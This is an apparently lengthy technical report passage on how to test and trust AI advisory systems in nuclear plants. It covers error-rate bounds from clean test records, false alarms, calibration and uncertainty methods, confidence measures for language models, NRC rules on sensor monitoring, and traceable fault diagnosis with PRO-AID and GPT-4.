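Suppose the system makes no errors in n independent tests that represent the conditions of use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Villarreal and colleagues' pump detector caught all 27 faults in its test, which only shows that its miss rate is below about 10.5% for faults like those.

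One error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 tests to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. The developer cannot return to the 3/n bound just by retraining the model to remove the error, because a change to the training data can alter the model's behavior on any input. Adelard therefore expects a complete revalidation after such a change, and the old test cases no longer count as unseen.

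The number of tests needed also depends on whether the developer reports a mean estimate of the failure probability or a 95% upper bound. Chu and colleagues chose 10,000 tests because no failures in that many would give a mean estimate of 1 in 10,000, assuming that every failure probability between zero and one was equally likely beforehand. The 95% upper bound from the same result would be 3 in 10,000. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, they would have needed about 30,000 tests with no failures.

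Running three million tests is impractical for most advisory systems. If each scenario takes ten minutes in real time, one test rig would need 57 years. A hundred rigs could finish in seven months, but someone would still have to devise millions of cases that represent real operation. If the system is a language model and an expert needs five minutes to grade each answer, the grading alone would take about 125 working years.

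It's tempting to reach a large n by taking one simulator run and varying it slightly. But if a model recognizes a leak of 3.0 gallons a minute, it will very probably recognize one of 3.1 gallons in the same run, so the second test adds almost nothing. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per run and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how far variants of the same run succeed or fail together. Take 3,000 tests made from 30 runs with 100 variants each. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth about 59 independent tests, and the bound is about 5%, not 0.1%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 30. A clean record gives no way to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to compare, so the cautious course is to count runs. The research-reactor study shows how far apart the two counts can be: its 200,000 seconds of normal data came from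 33 operations of the reactor.

The 3/n bound is better justified for the 10,000 shutdown tests, because Chu and colleagues drew each case at random from a defined set of accidents. The bound holds for that set, but it doesn't cover errors in the set itself. If the physics code gets a certain kind of accident wrong, every case of that kind will be wrong.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also think testing alone cannot provide significant assurance. One reason, according to Adelard, is that a neural network can fail at an odd point far from any limit, so engineers cannot test it at its limits and infer that it behaves predictably in between,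 as they do with conventional software.

This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI is right on every input, but a weaker one to a claim about its error rate, because random sampling does not assume that the model behaves smoothly between test points. If the model would get 1 in 100 cases wrong in service, it will also get about 1 in 100 random cases from the same population wrong, however irregularly the failures are distributed. The hard part is to show that the test population matches what the plant will produce. A developer might manage this for one kind of leak over a stated range of power, but probably not for "any question an operator might ask".

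### Rare faults and false alarms

A system can detect nearly every fault and still be wrong most times it speaks up. Suppose a fault is present in 1 shift in 1,000, and the system detects 99% of faults but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the shifts without one. In 100,000 shifts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
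| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are real. Healthy shifts are so common that a small error rate among them produces ten times as many alerts as the faults do. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change this, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% of shifts would make about half the alerts real.

In a control room with two 12-hour shifts a day, this system would give about eight alerts a year, seven of them false. A crew could tolerate that if each alert took ten minutes to check. Twenty such systems, each watching for a different fault, would give about 160 alerts a year.

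The unit of a false alarm rate also matters. A system that takes a reading every second makes 43,200 decisions in a 12-hour shift. If errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of shifts would allow only about one per 4 million readings. A rate of 1% per reading would mean about 432 false alarms per shift, too many for any crew to leave the system on.

For the same reason, a test set in which half the cases contain a fault is a poor guide to how trustworthy the alerts will be in the plant. In such a test, 99% of this system's alerts would be real. The developer has to combine the measured rates with an estimate of how common the fault is in the plant, and that estimate may be unreliable for rare faults.

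### 94% correct against one in a million

Bye doubts that accuracy of the kind AI engineers report is relevant to nuclear control at all. An engineer may be pleased with 94% correct answers, but nuclear process control, Bye argues, needs reliability of a completely different order, with failure rates around one in a million. (Bye writes the figure as "10E-6", which read literally is one in 100,000.)

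The contrast is a fair warning, but Bye gives no source for either number and no unit for the second. The 6% error rate is per answer, while one in a million could be per demand, per hour or per year. Published targets near that rate are for automatic shutdown. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, quotes a national requirement that the reactor's chance of failing to shut down on demand be below 1 in 100,000. The goal for the software that Chu and colleagues tested was 1 in 10,000. Bye's figure is therefore closer to a target for equipment that must work on its own when needed.

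Human operators do not achieve an error rate of one in a million either. Risk analysts commonly use human error probabilities of around 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and higher ones for confusing situations. Plants can tolerate these errors because they do not depend on every decision being right. Automatic systems shut down the reactor, spare pumps start, and crews usually have time to notice a mistake. It seems odd to demand that an advisor be thousands of times more reliable than the people it advises.

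The reply is right about the standard, but it does not show that 94% is accurate enough. A 6% error rate is worse than those human figures, though the tasks may differ too much for a direct comparison. AI errors can also be more closely linked than human ones, because two plants that run the same model will get the same wrong diagnosis from the same readings, while two crews may misread a situation in different ways. The three regulators similarly note that AI systems installed at several reactors could all fail from a common cause.

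So the required error rate depends on what the safety claim rests on. Bye accepts this elsewhere in the same paper, saying that where conventional systems run in parallel, the claim may rest on them and not on the AI. If a crew would act on the advice with no other way to discover a mistake in time, the claim rests on the AI, and testing is unlikely to support it. If the advice only gives an earlier warning than an ordinary alarm would, 94% may be good enough. The tolerable error rate for a particular task has to come from the plant's risk assessment.

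### What the surrounding system can contribute

The easiest protection is a narrow scope. Bye gives the example of a machine-learning controller that regulates the level in one tank. If engineers confine it to a few known inputs and outputs, they can test it for exactly that use, and backup safety systems deal with the consequences if it fails. An advisor that reports only thermal-barrier leaks is similarly confined, but no set of tests will represent everything users may ask a general assistant that answers any question about the plant.

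Conventional software can also check the AI's numbers against physics. If the AI reports that 5 gallons a minute are leaking into the cooling-water system, the tank on that system should be filling at a matching rate, after accounting for other flows. A few lines of code can compare the two rates and withhold the AI's figure if they disagree.

Fixed rules can block particular advice. In light of Three Mile Island, for example, a designer might forbid the system to recommend cutting emergency injection unless pressure and temperature show that the reactor's water is well below boiling. The regulators favor such limits, controlled by conventional systems, because trust can then rest on the wider architecture rather than on the AI component.

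Such checks greatly reduce testing only when they are simple enough for engineers to verify by inspection for every possible input, as they could with the injection rule but not with the neural network. Suppose the AI is wrong 6% of the time and a check that has to be tested instead stops 99% of its wrong answers. Then 6 in 10,000 answers would be wrong and still reach the crew. To show by testing that the check misses no more than 1% of errors, the developer needs about 300 wrong answers, and the check must stop all of them. The AI has to answer about 5,000 questions to produce that many errors. Testing the whole system directly for a rate of 6 in 10,000 also takes about 5,000 questions.

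A second AI is a poorer check. Adelard notes that developers can train the two models differently, but that the effect is unpredictable and both may share the same bad data or incomplete requirements. Developers can also limit the AI's output, but an AI that can give only a few safe answers may no longer be worth having.

None of these checks on output can catch an omission; only an independent indication can. In the plant that Godbole and colleagues simulated, a flow meter on the cooling-water return line already raises an alarm if a thermal-barrier leak grows large (above 50 gallons a minute in the simulator), and the crew then isolates the line. An AI that notices smaller leaks would give the crew extra time, and if it missed one, the alarm would still sound if the leak grew large enough.

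In that situation a developer needs to show much less about the AI, for instance that it catches at least nine in ten leaks between 2 and 50 gallons a minute. Showing this takes only 29 independent runs without a miss, plus enough normal operation to measure false alarms. This is enough only if the alarm doesn't depend on the same sensors as the AI, the crew keeps making the checks it made before, and the advice doesn't lead to a step that does harm before other evidence comes in. If the plant later cut back its manual checks because it had the AI, it would be relying on the AI to find small leaks, and 29 runs would no longer be enough.

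## How should the system report uncertainty, and how is that checked?

An error rate describes a whole set of cases, but an operator deals with one piece of advice at a time. If the system reports a thermal-barrier leak of 3 gallons a minute, the crew will want to know whether the true figure could be 1 or 6, and whether the cause could be something else. A label such as "90% confident" offers an answer, but it is a second claim about the system that accuracy tests alone don't support.

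### Where the uncertainty comes from

An advisory system has to cope with two kinds of uncertainty familiar to nuclear analysts, which Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model can reduce it.

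| Source | In the leak example | Would more training data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | A flow reading flickers around the true flow | No, but a better meter or an average of several readings would |
| Plant variability | Healthy flows differ with the season and with which pumps are running | Partly, if the sensors record whatever causes the difference |
| Model error | The network is too simple, or its training settled on a poor solution | Often, though some models need a different design |
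| Missing data | A level transmitter is out of service | Rarely; the plant needs the transmitter back, or another sensor |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The leak starts during startup, but all the training runs were at high power | Yes, but only data from startup |

In a machine-learning model these sources overlap, and Wu and colleagues say that analysts can usually measure only their combined effect. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which University of Tennessee engineers wrote for the agency in 2005, divides the total in a different way:

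expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance

Bias is the error that would remain if the developer averaged the estimates of many models, each trained on a different sample of data. Variance measures how much those estimates differ from one another. Training on more data mainly reduces the variance. Leaving out a relevant sensor biases the estimate, while adding irrelevant ones increases the variance.

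A published uncertainty figure may cover only one of these sources. For example, Godbole and colleagues added random errors to the inputs in their leak test. This shows the effect of sensor noise, but not how wrong their network might be about a leak unlike the simulated ones it trained on.

### Measuring calibration

A tester can check calibration only over many answers, because a single answer given at 90% confidence can be right or wrong without contradicting the 90%. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and calculates the share of right answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

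The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total, aₖ is the share that were right, and cₖ is the average stated confidence.

Suppose a system gives 300 answers in a test. It gives 200 of them at 90% confidence, and 160 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 100 at 60% confidence, and 60 of those are right. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second:

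ECE = (200/300) × 0.10 + (100/300) × 0 ≈ 0.067

All of this error comes from overconfidence in the answers that a crew would be most likely to believe. The ECE would have been the same if all 200 confident answers had been right, because the formula measures the size of the gap but not its direction. The zero for the second bin is also weak evidence of good calibration, because with only 100 answers, an observed 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 70%.

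The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For each answer, pᵢ is the stated confidence, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system that always reports 50% scores 0.25. The system in the example scores 0.193.

The two measures can disagree. Since 220 of the 300 answers were right, a system that reported 73% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of almost zero, but its confidence figures wouldn't help the crew tell good answers from bad ones. Its Brier score would be 0.196. If the original system had reported 80% on its confident answers and 60% on the rest, its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.187. A developer should report both numbers, along with the diagram.

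Even then, a good average can hide dangerous overconfidence in rare conditions. For example, a system might give 10,000 pieces of advice, all at 95% confidence. Suppose 9,900 concern steady operation, and 9,450 of those are right. The other 100 concern transients, such as the minutes after a pump trips, and only 50 of those are right. Overall, 9,500 of the 10,000 are right, so the ECE is zero, but in transients the system reports 95% confidence and is right only half the time.

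The remedy is to plot a separate reliability diagram for each class of plant condition. This takes many cases, since measuring a true rate of 90% to within 5 points requires about 140 independent ones.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the data. In service, all the networks receive the same readings, and the system uses the average of their outputs as its estimate and the spread as its measure of uncertainty. If five networks estimate a leak at between 2.9 and 3.1 gallons a minute, the system can report a narrow range, but not if their estimates run from 1 to 6. Networks with the same gaps in their training data may all make the same error, and the spread will then be small around a wrong estimate.

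A Bayesian method treats the model's internal parameters as uncertain. The developer starts with a prior distribution, which describes the parameter values that seem plausible before training, and updates it with the training data. The prediction is then an average over all parameter values, weighted by how plausible they still are:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is the new set of readings, y is the quantity to predict, D is the training data and θ is the set of parameters. Where the data are plentiful, the plausible parameter values give similar answers, so the predicted range for y is narrow.

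The exact calculation is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs one network many times with different random parts switched off. For smaller data sets, developers can use a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a mean and variance at every point. Its error bars widen quickly outside the range of the training data, as Wu and colleagues illustrate.

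In an earlier comparison on nuclear simulation data, Wu and colleagues found that ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks produced different uncertainty bands, which can't all be right. To find out which to believe, the developer has to compare the bands with outcomes that none of the models was trained on.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and uses its errors on known cases to set the width of the interval. For the leak estimate, the steps would be:

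1. Set aside n cases with known leak sizes that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each case.
3. Choose α, the share of misses that is tolerable, such as 10%.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For each new case, report the model's estimate plus or minus q.

With 99 cases and an α of 10%, the position is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 gallons a minute, the system turns an estimate of 3.0 into "2.6 to 3.4". The method then guarantees that

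P(the interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one gets wide intervals, provided that the set-aside cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 cases, so it has at least a 90% chance of having a rank of 90 or less.

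Engineers elsewhere already use the method for fault diagnosis, where it outputs a set of possible faults. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025), a study of the motors that move railway switches, used half of its test set as the set-aside cases and set α to 5%. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) gives an α of 1% as an example and argues that two candidate faults at 99% confidence are more useful to maintenance staff than one uncertain guess. An α of 1% needs at least 99 set-aside cases, which should come from separate events or simulator runs.

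An accident can violate the exchangeability condition. The set-aside cases come from normal operation or from faults that someone thought to simulate. In an accident, several systems may change at once, instruments may leave their usual range, and the crew may already have intervened. Such a case comes from a different population, so the errors on the set-aside cases don't limit how large the new error could be, even though the screen would still show plus or minus 0.4.

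The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, as *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, points out. If one case in 100 is a transient, a system's output could contain the truth in 90.8% of steady cases and only 10% of transients and still meet its 90% target. Setting q separately for transients would fix this, given enough simulated examples, but it would not help with a kind of accident that nobody had simulated.

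### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

The system therefore also needs a check on whether the current readings resemble its training data. The NRC's *Technical Review* is blunt about this: models that learn from plant data are incapable of making predictions outside the operating region those data cover. A developer can measure strangeness by the distance to the nearest training case, by the spread of an ensemble, or by the rebuilding error that Villarreal and colleagues used to detect pump faults. The conformal method can turn any of these measures into a test:

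p = (1 + number of set-aside cases at least as strange as the new one) / (n + 1)

If the system flags every input with a p of 1% or less, it will flag at most about 1% of familiar inputs. There is no similar limit on how many unfamiliar inputs it will miss, because an unfamiliar event can look ordinary in the readings the model receives, as the heat exchanger leak did in Villarreal and colleagues' test.

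A flag can also be ambiguous. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) describes software that learns the normal relationships among a plant's instruments and flags a reading for staff when it departs from its predicted value. The cause could be a faulty instrument or a plant condition missing from the training data, and a crew would respond differently to each.

When confidence is too low or the inputs are too unusual, the system can abstain. In the example of 300 answers, a confidence threshold between 60% and 90% would let through the 200 confident answers and withhold the other 100. The crew would receive 40 wrong answers instead of 80, but it would also lose 60 right ones.

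A system tends to withhold answers when the crew most wants help. Suppose it abstains on 2% of 10,000 routine questions and on 70% of 100 questions asked during transients. It has answered 97% of all questions, but only 30 of the 100 asked during transients. Lowering the threshold would produce more answers, but also more errors. Abstaining is probably less harmful than giving a wrong answer, as long as the crew still has its instruments and procedures. The screen still has to show an abstention plainly, because a blank space could also mean "no fault found". The developer should also report the abstention rate separately for each plant condition.

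### How confident is a language model?

Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model in three ways. They can read the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its answer. They can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Or they can ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in five small open models on four sets of general questions. To measure token probability, they kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They measured the ECE and how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

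| Confidence score | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence was off by 43 percentage points on average, which is far too much for a control room. The token probabilities were also badly calibrated, and they depended heavily on the prompt. For the same answers, their average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift in four larger models. A developer who uses token probabilities therefore has to settle on the exact prompt before measuring calibration, and measure again after any edit.

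*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models express near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers to multiple-choice science questions got Brier scores of 0.36 and 0.37 with two different prompts, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by reporting 50% every time. According to *Position* (2026), reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, can make calibration worse, so an upgraded model's calibration needs to be checked again even if its accuracy has improved.

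Agreement between a model's answers seems to be a somewhat better guide to uncertainty than its stated confidence or token probabilities. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4o on three sets of factual claims. The ECE ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 for stated confidence and from 0.22 to 0.41 for token probabilities. It was lowest on all three sets for a consistency measure, at 0.17 to 0.30, though this measure compared the model's judgments under different assumptions rather than simply counting repeated answers.

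*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used a method closer to plain repetition. It asked most questions four times, took the majority answer, and averaged the confidence stated with that answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6 percentage points on questions similar to the training data and 30.5 points on other questions. Extra training aimed at calibration cut these to 9.7 and 18.2 points, but the error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions.

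None of these studies used plant questions, and most of the models were small or fairly old, so a current model might do better. But even with a better model, ten repeated runs may all give the same wrong answer if the document search returns the procedure for the wrong unit every time. For now, the safest use of any of these scores is to rank answers and decide when the system should abstain, using a threshold that the developer has tested on the plant's own questions.

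### A worked case: hydrogen leaks on ships

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) describes an advisory system that combines several of these methods for staff who fuel ships with compressed hydrogen. In the first ten seconds after a sensor detects a leak, an ensemble of seven neural networks estimates the leak's size from 29 sensors. A Gaussian process then uses that estimate to forecast the hydrogen concentration throughout the space, with an interval around each forecast. The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of releases in a channel 5.8 meters long.

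The first version of the Gaussian process assumed a bell curve for the logarithm of the hydrogen concentration, and its 95% intervals often missed the true values in larger leaks. The team then switched to a beta distribution, which cannot go below zero or above 100%. The new intervals widened where data were scarce. On four experiments kept out of training, the average error was about 1.8 percentage points.

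| Stated coverage | Share of readings inside the interval | Average width, in points of hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

Flehmig and colleagues describe these intervals as both well calibrated and conservative. "Conservative" is more accurate, since a 50% interval that contains the truth 88% of the time is underconfident. They argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, which is fair, but it makes the intervals less useful. Hydrogen becomes flammable in air at a concentration of 4%, so a 95% interval nearly 13 percentage points wide will often include both harmless and flammable concentrations, and would then be little help in deciding whether to act.

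The coverage figures also apply only when the Gaussian process receives the true size of the leak. In service it would receive the ensemble's estimate, which raised the average error to about 2.5 points. The study reports no coverage for the two stages together. The ensemble severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram a second, which were rare in its training data. The Gaussian process treats the estimate as exact, so for these leaks its intervals would center on concentrations that are too low. A wide spread among the ensemble's seven networks is supposed to flag such cases, but the study does not test whether it does. The monitor for out-of-distribution inputs exists only as a design.

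Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to err on the side of triggering a protective step when a forecast is uncertain. As the forecast nears the flammable limit, the display would recommend slower fueling or more ventilation, and the operator would decide. A separate conventional system would stop the fueling if the sensors reached the limit. The team also wants operators to help develop the system or be trained to interpret its uncertainty. No operators took part in the study, and separate experiments are needed to test how people respond to displayed confidence.

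In a reactor, the safe action can depend on the diagnosis. Cutting back emergency injection is correct in some situations, but at Three Mile Island it helped uncover the core. The rule "when in doubt, act" therefore suits reactors less well than hydrogen fueling, where acting means stopping, which is safe.

### What the NRC required of sensor monitoring

The NRC has dealt with a narrower version of this problem before. Dennis (2025), an NRC data scientist, names two earlier evaluations of machine learning that inform the agency's approach to AI today in the presentation *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*: a July 2000 safety evaluation (ML003734509) and the *Technical Review* (NUREG/CR-6895).

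Both concern instrument calibration, which here means checking a sensor against a known signal and adjusting it. Plants did this for every redundant safety sensor at each refueling, although fewer than 5% needed correction. EPRI proposed that software estimate what each sensor should read. Technicians would then recalibrate only the sensors that had drifted from the estimate, plus at least one from each redundant group at every refueling. Some sensors could go up to eight years between manual calibrations.

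The NRC staff accepted the idea but listed its weaknesses in their safety evaluation, reprinted in EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002). The software's estimate was less accurate than a technician's test signal, and nobody could trace its accuracy to national standards. The software also checked each sensor only at the plant's usual operating point. The staff therefore set 14 requirements. A plant had to put numerical bounds on the estimate's uncertainty and allow for it, either in the limits for acceptable drift or in the calculations behind the trip setpoints, the readings at which automatic protection acts. The limit for acceptable drift had to meet a "95%/95%" standard, which by the usual convention means 95% confidence that the limit holds in at least 95% of cases.

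The *Technical Review* shows how uncertainty uses up part of the permitted drift. In simplified form:

A = √(D² − U² − S²)

D is the drift and calibration error that the setpoint calculations already allow, U is the uncertainty of the software's estimate, and S is a penalty for checking at only one operating point. A is the deviation beyond which the plant must declare the sensor inoperable. If D is 1% of the sensor's range and S is 0.25%, the minimum EPRI recommended, then A is 0.76% when U is 0.6%, but only 0.36% when U is 0.9%. With the smaller A, the plant may have to take action on sensors that are working well. The plant therefore has a reason to build a better model, but also a reason to understate U, so somebody independent should check the figure.

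One way the staff handled unfamiliar conditions was to require plants to leave out sensors that always sit at one end of their range in normal operation, unless a plant could justify including them. The flow meter for auxiliary feedwater, for example, reads zero while the plant runs normally, so a failed meter could give the same reading as a working one. The software also had to distinguish a drifting sensor from a real change in the plant, or the plant had to control when and how it took the readings.

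The staff did not review or endorse either of the two algorithms in EPRI's proposal. They left the choice to each plant and required a full functional test, with signals of known accuracy, before first use and before each scheduled check. Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation (AMS) says that in August 2021 the NRC approved the company's method for extending calibration intervals.

This approach would suit numerical advice, such as the size of a leak, because the uncertainty can tighten an action limit in the same way. A diagnosis during an accident is harder to check because the crew has no known reference for the cause, whereas a technician who doubts the software can check it by connecting a test signal to the sensor.

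## How can an operator or reviewer trace the basis of a piece of advice?

A crew can rarely test a diagnosis directly, but it can check the grounds for it if the system gives a traceable basis. A traceable basis is a record of the measurements, documents and inference steps behind the advice that another person can check. Vendors and researchers more often use the word "transparency", which can mean at least four different things.

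| Question | Possible answer for a suspected leak | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work inside? | "It is a three-layer network with these weights" | Why it reported a leak today |
| Why did it give this output? | "More water is leaving than entering, and a leak would cause that" | Whether the flow meters are right |
| What evidence did it use? | "Four readings from 14:20 and one procedure" | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
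| What is it for, and where does it fail? | "Leaks above 2 gallons a minute, at 50% to 100% power" | Whether this particular answer is right |

A developer can answer one of these questions well without answering the others. For instance, anyone can download every weight of an open model, but the weights are billions of numbers, and people can't tell why the model gave a particular answer by reading them.

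Bye uses a simpler division, credited to the human factors researchers Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson. In Bye's account, "seeing-into" transparency tries to explain the automation itself, and "seeing-through" transparency its function or use. Bye does not expect AI to offer seeing-into transparency, but thinks a system might still explain the reasons and judgment behind its conclusions.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses "seeing-through" to describe technology that works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it, which is almost the opposite of a system that shows its reasoning. The paper's example is the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. In two fatal crashes, false sensor readings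 triggered it and the pilots struggled against it. A vendor who promises a regulator "seeing-through transparency" could therefore mean either that the system explains its reasons or that it explains nothing.

Skraaning and colleagues accept some hidden automation, such as electronic stability control in cars, which they note works silently and saves thousands of lives. An advisory AI can't work that way, because it has an effect only when somebody reads its output. Skraaning and colleagues also draw a distinction that is more useful here, between comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict a system, and traceability, which lets plant owners and regulators find out how and why it failed.

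### PRO-AID, from readings to ranked faults

PRO-AID, the diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory, shows what traceable inference can look like, because physics connects each fault to its symptoms. Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The program builds a physics model of the healthy system from standard parts such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers, and fits the unknown parameters to data from normal operation.
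2. Where the plant has no sensor, the program may be able to calculate the missing value from the conservation of mass and energy. The result is a "virtual sensor", which is valid only if the sensors and equipment behind the calculation are healthy.
3. The program compares what the model predicts with what the sensors show. The difference is called a residual.
4. A statistical test decides whether a residual is larger than noise and model error would explain. If so, it counts as a symptom.
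5. The program looks up which faults could have caused each symptom, including faults that would have spoiled a virtual sensor.
6. It starts from a prior probability for each fault, updates it with the symptoms, and ranks the faults.

The residual for a leak is simple. If w_in and w_out are the measured flows into and out of a section of pipework, then in steady conditions

r = w_in − w_out

should be close to zero. A leak can disturb this balance, but so can a faulty flow meter. To choose between them, the program uses Bayes' rule:

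P(fault | symptoms) = P(symptoms | fault) × P(fault) / P(symptoms)

The thermal-barrier leak can be worked through with invented numbers. The prior probability is 1 in 1,000 for a leak and 1 in 100 for a faulty flow meter. In this example, either fault would certainly upset the flow balance, and nothing else could. Given only that symptom, the meter is the more likely cause, at about 91%. Then the level in the cooling-water tank starts to rise. A leak would cause this 95% of the time. A faulty meter would not cause it, but the level would rise by chance in perhaps 1% of faulty-meter cases. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the rise gives weights of 0.001 × 0.95 for the leak and 0.01 × 0.01 for the meter, so the leak is now about 90% likely.

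An operator can follow this reasoning and check it in reverse by working out what a leak would do to each instrument. The result still depends on the priors. If meters of this type fail five times as often as the developer assumed, the leak is only 66% likely given the same symptoms. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock review built on PRO-AID, in which the reviewers asked how the developer should set the priors.

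Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on data from a working plant's feedwater system, which supplies water to make steam. Just after a startup, it pointed to faults in two feedwater heaters. The team made this diagnosis blind, and the plant's operator later confirmed it. This is better evidence than most systems in this field have, but one confirmed event can't establish an error rate. The program can rank only the faults its model represents, so a clear chain of reasoning may still lead to the wrong fault.

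### A language model that explains the diagnosis

PRO-AID's raw output is a set of residuals and probabilities, which few operators would want to interpret during an upset. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) therefore connects it to OpenAI's GPT-4. PRO-AID makes the diagnosis, ordinary software gathers the relevant residuals and sensor data, and GPT-4 puts them into words and answers questions. This design is sensible because a badly worded explanation doesn't change the underlying diagnosis, which someone else can still check.

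In a demonstration on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne, staff added a false 10°C to the output of one thermocouple, TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals became abnormal in a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor, and GPT-4 reported the fault correctly.

GPT-4's explanations were weaker. When asked why the other faults had been ruled out, its answer was that they would have produced a different pattern, with no description of the difference. The sensor lists it printed partly answer the question. TC 117 feeds all five abnormal residuals, while each of the other three thermocouples is absent from one of them. However, a flow meter also feeds all five. The numbering of the residuals implies a sixth that stayed normal, which probably ruled out the flow meter, but GPT-4's explanation left this out.

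In another answer, about a healthy thermocouple, GPT-4 wrote that the sensor's readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that it was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this answer as correct, and its conclusion was. But the evidence it gave suggested a fault, so an operator who checked the reasoning would have had good grounds to reject a true conclusion.

GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably write better explanations. Later systems have kept the same division of labor. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) sends some questions to a diagnostic calculation. For others, it adds facts to the language model's prompt from a knowledge graph, which maps components and how they depend on one another. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*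 (2026) uses language models to build the diagnostic model itself from engineering documents.

Argonne says PRO-AID has been used in simulator studies with nuclear operators and on data from two US utilities, and that a vision-language model now converts the plant's piping diagram into the program's input file. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the physics-based diagnosis depend on a generative model's output. If that model misses a branch pipe, the diagnosis can be wrong even if every later step is valid. An engineer therefore has to check the converted diagram against the original, and the record should include both.

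### Why a list of influential sensors is not a cause

Many diagnostic systems are neural networks with no physics model to consult. Developers often explain them by feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. One popular method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

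Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the readings in S. The score φᵢ is the average change in the expected output from adding reading i, taken over every order in which the readings could be added.

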